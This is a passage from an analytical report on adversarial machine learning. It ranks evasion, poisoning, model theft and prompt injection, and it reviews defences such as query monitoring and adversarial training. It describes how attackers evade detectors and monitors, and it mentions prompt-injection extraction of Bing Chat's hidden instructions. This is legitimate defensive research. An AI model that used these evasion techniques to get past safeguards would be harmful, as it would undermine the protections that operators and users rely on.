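More recent evidence from companies mostly concerns risks they recognise. *Unmitigated?* quotes statements on AI security by some of the world's largest companies, and several of these statements mention prompt injection or data poisoning. They show what the companies are preparing for, but don't include the number of attacks the companies have suffered.

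### If prompt injection counts as evasion

Counting prompt injection as evasion could change the ranking more than any of these surveys. In both attacks, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. ATLAS and NIST still classify the two separately, and *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the different codes that each catalogue gives them.

Several sources suggest prompt injection is now the most prominent attack on language models. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks it first among vulnerabilities in applications that use these models. *SoK* (2026) examines thirteen named incidents that became public between 2024 and 2026. The September 2025 update to ATLAS focused on AI agents, and MITRE (2026) chose prompt injection against companies' chatbots for some of its first simulated attacks.

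Whether evasion is the most prevalent attack may depend on whether prompt injection counts as a form of it. If it does, the combined category comes first among recently disclosed attacks on generative AI. If prompt injection is a separate category, it probably comes first, with evasion second at best.

Even the position of prompt injection is uncertain, because a ranking of vulnerabilities doesn't measure how often attacks happen. OWASP (2025) says its list of incidents is incomplete and mixes documented exploits with research. The thirteen incidents in *SoK* are public disclosures, which may include flaws that researchers found but no criminal had used.

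Other examples are hard to classify. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* lists a 2023 case in which someone used prompt injection to make Microsoft's Bing Chat reveal its hidden instructions. The case could count as prompt injection or as theft of information, and NIST has a separate code for extracting prompts. The same list includes a leak of 1.5 million access tokens from a platform for AI agents, but does not attribute it to prompt injection.

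Merging the categories would not support the narrower claim about small computed perturbations either, because an injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence written by hand. *SoK* finds that much of the ingenuity in its thirteen incidents went into getting the text to the model or hiding it from people.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

The number of reported attacks of a given kind depends on three quantities:

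$$R = N \times d \times r,$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks, $d$ the share that victims detect and $r$ the share of detected attacks that they report. Suppose there were 10,000 evasion attacks, of which victims detected 1% and reported a tenth of those. There would be 10 reports. Fifty poisoning attacks would also produce 10 reports if victims detected half and reported two fifths of those. The public record would show a tie, although evasion was 200 times as common.

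Nobody has measured $d$ or $r$ for these attacks, but both are probably low and probably differ by type. Model theft and successful evasion can both look like ordinary use. Even when a failure is visible, as with the self-driving vehicles in Grosse's survey, the people responsible for the system may not know whether an attacker caused it.

Reporting has its own obstacles. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for outsiders to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies may also prefer to keep attacks quiet. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site that MITRE launched for companies to report attacks on their AI in confidence. These reports may improve MITRE's own knowledge, but they will not appear in public counts.

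The size of a collection also depends on its rules for what to include. The same article gives 1,140 incidents for the AI Incident Database, while a mostly automated tracker from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was adding about 330 reports a month. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index of public disclosures, has more than 7,000 entries. These figures cannot be compared directly, and adding them together would count many events more than once.

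Even a complete count of attacks would not show how great the risk is unless it were compared with the number of opportunities to attack. A spam filter may receive thousands of altered messages a day, while a company might train a model only once a year, so attackers can have far more opportunities for evasion than for poisoning. The existing sources also count different things. ATLAS counts case studies, the AI Incident Database counts harms, and Grosse's surveys count practitioners, some of whom may work for the same employer. A fair comparison would require asking a representative sample of organisations how many confirmed attacks of each kind they had suffered over the same period, and how many systems they had in use.

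## Threat analysis: why attackers change inputs, and what raises their costs

Reported incidents are too few to rank the attacks by frequency, but attackers' incentives give a separate reason to expect evasion to be the most common. For many deployed systems, though not all, changing the input is the easiest way for an outsider to change the output. Where this is true, we should also expect most attackers not to bother with small computed perturbations.

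### Access, delay and cost

Anyone who may use a system can send it an input, so a spammer needs only an email account. Feedback is often quick, because the spammer can write to a test address and see whether the message arrives. Failed attempts cost little, and attackers can repeat them. If a trick works with probability $s$ each time, independently, the chance that it works at least once in $k$ attempts is

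$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

A trick that works 5% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 60 attempts. A success also benefits the attacker immediately, because the message reaches a potential victim.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | When it pays | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Can send inputs | Immediately | Finding a change that works |
| Poisoning | Can alter training data, labels or the model | Usually after the next training run | Surviving data checks, then waiting |
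| Model theft | Can send many inputs and see the outputs | After building a usable copy | The number of queries, and the value of the copy |

A company can make poisoning harder by controlling its data. Raff and colleagues suggest digitally signing each training example and its label, which would expose any later change. A company that finds poisoned data can also go back to an older copy. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti conclude in *Multi-SpacePhish* that phishers are unlikely to attack at the training stage, because security companies protect their training data well and breaking in would make the campaign much more expensive.

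Model theft requires much the same access as evasion but often gains the attacker less. Raff and colleagues discuss an experiment that copied a translation service for one pair of languages. Copying a whole service with more than 100 languages would take over 5,000 such runs, so building a new service would make as much sense. Theft can also help with evasion, because an attacker can use the copied model as a substitute for the target when preparing an attack.

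Raff and colleagues rate evasion by an attacker with limited knowledge of the model as "realistic", model theft as "solvable" and poisoning as "unrealistic". These ratings are their judgments about an average company, not measurements. The "solvable" rating is generous because it relies largely on differential privacy, which adds randomness to hide individual training records. Raff and colleagues accept that this only slows down model theft.

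### Where the argument weakens

Evasion loses much of its advantage over poisoning when a model keeps learning from its users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and users soon taught it to write racist messages. They could alter Tay's training data just by sending it messages, so poisoning it was about as easy and nearly as fast as evading an ordinary filter.

Outsiders can also attack a model by poisoning training data on the public web, which Grosse and colleagues estimated was possible for about 40% of models. The poisoner has to wait for a company to collect the data and train on it. But one poisoned page could affect several companies' models, whereas an evasive input usually has to work on each system separately.

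Evasion is harder when the attacker cannot see the result. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on a hospital system designed to detect staff who open patients' records without good reason. In the more realistic version of the attack, the attacker knew only part of the access log. They calculate that 30% of one week's log is about 25,000 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. The attack also assumed that the doctor had the detection model, but a hospital has no reason to give its doctors the model or that much of the log.

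Some attackers can infer the result indirectly. For example, malware that suddenly stops contacting its operator has probably been caught. But that feedback is slow, and each failure may lead to an investigation. A social media site might ban a user after one prohibited picture, which would make 60 attempts much harder.

### Why cheap changes usually beat computed ones

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers have to preserve when they change an input. Their answers depend on the crime:

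| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An appearance identical to a given original | No convincing example found |
| The content of a given original | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The look or sound of some genuine input | Disguising a banned visitor's face while guards are watching |
| A message or function, in any form | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

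Viewers of an illegal stream will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the streamer does not need an invisible change. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change could be easier to deny or stay in use for longer, but they found no product where the attacker had to make the change undetectable.

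The preference for crude changes also follows from arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt costs $1 and a crude change works one time in 20, so each success costs $20 on average. A computed attack works nine times in ten, which lowers the cost of attempts to about $1.10 per success, but it takes $5,000 to prepare. The attacker needs about 265 successes to recover that $5,000. If the defender replaces the model before then, crude changes would have been cheaper. Published weights, free attack software or a change that works on many systems would make computed attacks more attractive by lowering the cost per success.

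Phishers have little reason to put much effort into preparation. Most attempts fail even when the page gets past the detector, because the victim still has to enter a password, and the page becomes useless once it is on a blocklist. *Multi-SpacePhish* cites a project in which learning to evade a detector built into users' own software took more than 24 hours of queries. The owner could undo that work by retraining the detector.

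Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti therefore tested changes that a phisher could make in minutes, such as shortening the page's address or adding invisible links to its code. They trained 18 detectors and tried 12 kinds of attack. The realistic attacks reduced performance by 3% to 10%, and some detectors were unaffected. In another experiment, detection fell from 95% to zero. But that attacker could also change values inside the detector, and someone with that much access would probably have simpler options.

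Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He thought it mattered whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether several models share them. Gradient attacks find such errors very reliably. Gilmer's examples therefore explain why most attackers have not needed gradient attacks, but do not show that these attacks would be useless to someone who had run out of easier methods.

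### The dispute over network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detector looks for malicious traffic. It summarises each connection as a list of features, such as its duration and largest packet size, and a model then classifies the list. Many research attacks alter this list directly, but a real intruder can change it only by altering the traffic.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed attacks published since 2022 and argue that this difference makes most of them impractical. Some features, such as the number of bytes the target sends back, are outside the intruder's control. Others depend on each other, so an intruder cannot lengthen a connection while shortening every gap between its packets. The altered traffic must still reach its target and do harm, which many attack papers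 do not check. Outsiders also do not normally see the detector's output. An intruder who had gained control of the detector could simply try changes until one worked, without computing a gradient.

They also tested whether retraining makes an attacker's knowledge outdated. They trained three detectors on a public collection of network traffic and retrained them daily, then attacked each using gradients from the current model and from versions one and two days old. The table shows the share of malicious traffic that each detector still caught under projected gradient descent.

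| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise overall accuracy, which fell to 58.4% for the convolutional network. Most of that loss came from false alarms on harmless traffic, which they had also perturbed. An intruder has no obvious reason to do that, so the share of malicious traffic caught is the better measure.

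Even one day's delay helped the defender considerably, but the test covered only three days and one collection, and the attacker reused old gradients instead of training a new substitute model. The linear model's complete recovery is surprising because perturbations often transfer between models trained on similar data, and each day's training set included examples from earlier days. I don't expect every retrained detector to recover so well.

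Other researchers have designed attacks that avoid some of these objections. elShehaby and Matrawy discuss three, and find a catch in each:

- One adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets. It requires no knowledge of the detector, but it works inconsistently and can make malicious traffic easier to spot.
- Another infers the detector's behaviour from clues such as response times and processor use, which also vary with the load on the network.
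- The third trains a substitute on traffic that infected machines have recorded. Its test gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

They still think these attacks could do serious damage, and they consider the random bytes the most practical. So the dispute is mainly about gradient attacks, and the case against the usual laboratory version is strong. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reaches the same conclusion, but the same two researchers wrote it, so it adds no independent support.

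### Detecting repeated queries

An attacker who searches for a perturbation by trial and error sends many nearly identical inputs. A service can look for this pattern without knowing whether any single input is adversarial, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the idea on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them adversarially trained. They ran projected gradient descent and Square Attack on 100 images each, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Without monitoring, every attack eventually succeeded. They then added three detectors, each of which compared a new query with the previous 50. One measured the largest difference in any pixel. The other two, including the published system Blacklight, compared short codes that similar images tend to share. To succeed, an attacker now had to fool the network before the detector raised an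 alarm.

| Detector | PGD, ordinary network | PGD, adversarially trained | Square Attack, ordinary network | Square Attack, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest pixel difference | 35 | 6 | 34 | 24 |
| Locality-sensitive hash | 49 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Blacklight | 41 | 7 | 24 | 13 |

Monitoring worked best with the adversarially trained network, because attacks on it took more queries, which gave the detector more chances to catch them. Most of the successful PGD attacks on the ordinary network needed only one round, so the detector had nothing to compare.

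However, the PGD columns probably overstate the protection. An attacker with the weights or a good substitute model can prepare the image elsewhere and submit only the finished version, and the queries used to train a substitute can be ordinary, unrelated pictures. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring does not stop this kind of attack.

Attackers can also hide their queries among harmless ones. With 35 unrelated images between rounds, PGD's successes against Blacklight and the adversarially trained network rose from 7 to 25, and Square Attack's rose from 13 to 23 (ten of its 100 trials have no reported outcome). Eykholt and colleagues report almost 100% success with longer gaps. Square Attack needed about 15 rounds on this network, so gaps of 50 images would add about 700 queries. These would hinder an attacker only if the service charges for queries or limits their number.

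A longer memory makes this trick harder. An attacker could respond by spreading the queries over many accounts, so the service has to compare queries across all its users. On a busy service, other people's queries would then push the attacker's out of a short memory without any effort by the attacker. Comparing everyone's queries could also cause false alarms. Blacklight raised none on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. This is encouraging, but real use is a harder test than research collections, because users upload the same popular picture or retry a failed upload, and the detector would have to tell them apart from an attacker.

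### Hidden scores, secret parts and human review

A service can make attacks harder by returning less information. If it hides its confidence scores, the attacker has to use a label-only method such as HopSkipJump, which usually takes more queries. Proofpoint's spam filter, by contrast, exposed its scores in email headers. Hiding scores does little against an attacker who trains a substitute model on the service's labels, and it also keeps honest users from seeing when the model is unsure.

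Secret components can help too, as the keyed model in Gmail did. Raff and colleagues cite a test in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. But a company cannot keep a component secret after shipping it to customers. Researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance, found a list it used to avoid false alarms on legitimate programs, and copied text from those programs into malicious files, which Cylance then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues, who generally argue against robust models, call robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in this case.

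Human review hinders attackers most when a person can easily see the error. A driver who alters a number plate to confuse a traffic camera may only prompt someone to examine the photograph. A guard can compare a visitor's face with the picture that a recognition system matched to it. But reviewers can help only if they see the altered inputs. Sigma's analysts never saw the phishing pages that completely fooled its detector.

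Random audits avoid that problem. If reviewers check $n$ randomly chosen predictions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that the true share of attacks is below about $3/n$. For 3,000 predictions, that limit is 0.1%, which would still allow up to 10,000 attacks a day on a service that handles ten million messages a day. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see.

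Sometimes a different process is the better safeguard. Raff and colleagues think the tax office in the Chinese fraud case could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. An animated photograph would then not have been enough.

### Whether these measures can replace a robust model

Raff and colleagues use a simple model of costs to argue that most companies should not build robust models. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more errors under attack than it does otherwise. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if

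$$z < pA.$$

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse overall. This leaves out the cost of training, which can reportedly be 100 to 1,000 times as high for the robust model. Measures outside the model reduce $p$, the share of inputs that are attacks, which further weakens the case for robustness.

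The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If an error under attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

$$z < \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

With $k = 10$ and the other numbers unchanged, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to 8.7 points, and a robust model could easily be worthwhile. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss falls to about 0.1 points. A bank and a photo-sorting app could therefore use the same formula and reach opposite decisions. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for some banks, governments and companies that supply models to others, once a risk assessment has shown which models need them.

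Gilmer and colleagues report a similar comparison using measured accuracies. A model trained to resist small perturbations was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the kind of attack tested.

That last condition matters because a model can resist faint perturbations and still fail against crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence against perturbations bounded in the L-infinity norm, by drawing a line at a random angle across each digit. They needed a median of six queries to cause an error and used no knowledge of the network. The digits remained readable, and an attacker could draw such lines with a pen.

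The main reply in favour of robust models is that some attackers need only one attempt. Query limits, monitoring and bans work by making it difficult to search for an input that fools the model. They do little if the attacker has already prepared one elsewhere, and Eykholt and colleagues agree that the model itself must then resist it. I think most services that outsiders can reach only through queries should start with the measures around the model. Those measures are a poor substitute for robustness in software that attackers can obtain and study.

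### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. These include poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which covers every kind of evasion.

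The Article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy and does not mention adversarial training. It covers detection and response as well as prevention, so a provider could meet part of the duty with monitoring and human review if these suited the risk.

The Act originally set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On that timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind any provider in December 2026.

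Even then, it will not directly cover many of the systems for which evasion is best documented. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary spam, phishing or malware filters. The list also exempts biometric checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, probably including face checks like the one in the Chinese tax fraud. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 does not apply directly to the cameras that read traffic signs.

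## Tests of adversarial training

Unlike query limits and human review, adversarial training changes the model itself. While the model learns, a computer keeps attacking it and trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes this family of defences as the most widely studied and tested. On small colour pictures, adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 75%, but it takes far more computing time and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

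### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss low. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

For the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most for one input. The defender looks for parameters that keep these worst losses low on average, which is the outer minimum.

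A model is guaranteed to withstand every permitted perturbation of an input if the highest loss they can cause is low enough. Computing that maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it.

One training step has four parts:

1. The computer takes a small batch of training images.
2. It attacks each image, using the model's current parameters.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
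4. It adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that loss.

The next step attacks the updated model, so the adversarial examples change as the model does.

The fourth part treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient computed at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, and the attack finds the maximum only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily anyway.

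### The linear case

A linear classifier needs no search, because the worst perturbation always lowers the correct class's score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, the worst-case loss is

$$\ln\Big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)\,+\,\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|}\Big).$$

The four-pixel classifier's weights have a total size of 4, and a budget of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.74, the same loss the attack reached earlier.

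Suppose the computer now takes one large training step on the attacked image, subtracting the full gradient from the weights. They change from (1, −1, 1, −1) to about (1.26, −0.74, 1.21, −0.74). The original image now scores 0.77, and the worst attack leaves it at 0.38, which is still correct. An ordinary step on the unaltered image would also have made this image safe, but it would have raised the total size of the weights to 4.13, while the adversarial step lowered it to 3.95. (Both steps also make the classifier readier to answer A, which training on images from class B would correct.)

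The extra term acts as a penalty on the weights and affects weak inputs most. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, each weak input adds 0.03 times its weight to the score for the correct class on average, and the attacker can subtract 0.06 times its weight. The worst-case loss is lowest when the classifier gives those inputs zero weight, even though they help on ordinary data.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with a standard form of regularisation that adds a multiple of $\sum_i |w_i|$ to the loss. The adversarial penalty is applied inside the loss function, so its effect becomes small once the classifier is confident. If an image scores 5 and an attack can lower that score by 0.4, the loss rises only from 0.007 to 0.010. The standard penalty with the same coefficient would add 0.4 to the loss however confident the classifier was. In their tests on digits, adversarial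 training worked well with a budget of 0.25. A standard penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network's error rate on its training images stayed above 5%.

### From one gradient step to many

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to generate attacks during training, and gave equal weight to the loss on original and attacked digits. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on original digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to 0.78% after they enlarged the network and changed when training stopped. By comparison, a network trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits.

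The 17.9% came from the same one-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues showed how misleading such a test can be. When the budget was large, networks trained against the one-step attack overfitted to the narrow range of examples it produces, did poorly on ordinary images, and had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD). At small budgets the loss is closer to linear, so the two attacks find similar examples and one-step training is more reasonable.

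Mądry and colleagues therefore trained their networks on examples generated by PGD. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack. CIFAR-10 was harder. When they trained with a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps per image, accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

| Attack on the trained CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
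|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinary network of the same design | 86.0% |

The last row may be the most relevant to products with secret weights. An attacker who used an ordinary substitute model gained almost nothing. An attacker who guessed the defence and trained a robust substitute did much better, but still worse than one with the actual weights.

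Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give the same answer for every image. A robust boundary has to stay outside a box of possible images around each training image, so it is more complicated than one that only separates the training images.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

To compare defences fairly, researchers needed one strong attack that everyone would run in the same way. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Researchers don't have to choose settings for AutoAttack, so they can't accidentally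 weaken it by choosing poor ones.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on 40 out of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same. Each attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the classifier on 50 images, which lowers it to 50%. Croce and Hein also found classifiers on which one of the attacks failed dramatically while another worked well.

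RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and records the lowest accuracy found for each model. Four of the 98 defended models on its CIFAR-10 list keep less than 2% accuracy at 8/255.

Like all results from attacks, these scores are upper limits on robust accuracy. One small network on the list also has a lower limit, because its developers can prove that it classifies at least 32.24% of test images correctly under any permitted perturbation. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

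### The highest scores

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher result that is not on the leaderboard. That result comes from a vision transformer instead of the wide convolutional networks that had held the record for years.

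For ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the leaderboard's best model in July 2026 was a transformer with an added operation called MeanSparse, according to Bunzel.

| Model | Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wide network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry's method, 2017 (retested with AutoAttack) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
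| Leaderboard's top entry, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Transformer with MeanSparse, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet score may be too high. MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal activity, also seemed to raise the best CIFAR-10 network's score from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that accounted for MeanSparse lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. A similar attack might also lower the ImageNet model's score.

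The leaderboard also leaves out some strong ImageNet results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that adversarial training on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images, beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. The best leaderboard score at the time was about 59.6%, which would put the new result near 71%.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from adding training images made by image generators. In one of Wu's experiments, a transformer trained only on the original images had 56.9% accuracy under PGD. When generated images made up nine tenths of the training data, accuracy under PGD rose to 73.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

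At a robust accuracy of 75%, an attack still succeeds on one image in four, and many attackers can choose which image to start with. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with ten suitable images would have about a 94% chance of succeeding with at least one.

### The 2024 scaling study

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

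$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. $E$ is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and it depends on the quality of the images.

The study showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. The study also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the study's best model had used.

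To see whether people would do better, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images their best model had got wrong, and recognised about 64%. If they would also have recognised every image the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images "invalid" because the attack had left no clear picture of the original object. In some of these, most people saw the same wrong animal as the network did. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. A budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 pictures show, at least when the attack targets a robust network, so 100% is the wrong goal for this test.

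The close match between the forecast and the human score is weaker support than it looks. The forecast extends a curve far beyond the data. The human score comes from three researchers looking at tiny pictures. Nobody had designed the perturbations to fool people, so an attack aimed at human vision might have lowered the score.

The 2025 transformer fits the expectation of slow progress. Wu and colleagues trained their largest model for 10,000 epochs, which is about 500 million images if an epoch means 50,000, as it usually does for CIFAR-10. At the speed they report, this took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. The model's robust accuracy was 1.3 points higher than the 2024 model's, and its clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

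### Robust vision-language encoders

Many vision-language models process images with an encoder trained like CLIP. An attack on the encoder can mislead every system built on it, and a robust encoder could protect them all. Earlier teams took OpenAI's trained CLIP model and briefly trained it further on ImageNet pictures altered by an attack. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used attacked pictures from the start of training, again drawn from DataComp-1B. At each step, the attack altered pictures to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match them to the right ones.

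The table compares their encoder, ΔCLIP, with the original and with two briefly retrained versions, TeCoA and FARE. The difficult photographs are from ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range (an L-infinity limit).

| Encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | Difficult photographs, unaltered | Difficult photographs, attacked |
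|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 3.0% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 2.6% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 21.6% |

On clean images, ΔCLIP's accuracy was less than two points below the original CLIP's on ImageNet and 31 points below it on difficult photographs, but 7 points above it on sketches. The paper describes little to no loss on clean data, but the drop on difficult photographs suggests a larger one. Adversarial training may not explain all of these differences, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network with different training data.

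The team also tried adversarial training on the whole vision-language model, using pictures altered to make the model predict the wrong next word. This added some robustness when the model used ΔCLIP. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, training collapsed and the model became useless. A company therefore probably can't make an existing vision-language model robust by adding adversarial training at the end of training.

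### Computing time and clean accuracy

Most of the extra computing time goes into making the attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with ten attack steps per image takes nine times as much computing time as an ordinary one. Wang's team gives a typical range of five to ten times. Training ΔCLIP took less time because it started with small images and only two attack steps, then moved to larger images with three and four. Robust models also tend to need more parameters and more data, which may explain why Raff and colleagues quoted totals of 100 to 1,000 times those of ordinary training.

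Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 models on RobustBench. The table gives the average loss in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Test | Below the best ordinary model | Below an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|
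| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The second column is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs. It is still rough, because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half the models. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss is 14.0 points. The averages also include models from as early as 2018, and recent models lose less accuracy. In two cases the robust model was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

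Even a small loss of accuracy can mean many more errors. Wu's robust transformer gets 4.24% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, about eight times the 0.5% error rate of the best standard model.

These measurements also tighten the cost comparison of Raff and colleagues, who assumed that a robust model makes no extra errors under attack. If its accuracy under attack is $R$, attacks make up a share $p$ of inputs, and every attack fools the ordinary model, then the robust model is worth having only if its loss of clean accuracy is below

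$$\frac{pR}{1-p}.$$

With an $R$ of 62% and a loss of 8.5 points, roughly the ImageNet figures, adversarial training is worthwhile only if attacks make up more than 12% of inputs, assuming all errors are equally harmful.

### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a model for the perturbations used in training, and its protection can end abruptly beyond them. Mądry's MNIST network lost accuracy sharply once the L-infinity budget passed the 0.3 used in training. The network seemed to resist L2 attacks, with quite good accuracy at a budget of 4.5, but those attacks relied on gradients. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, later defeated a network trained the same way at an L2 budget of 2.5.

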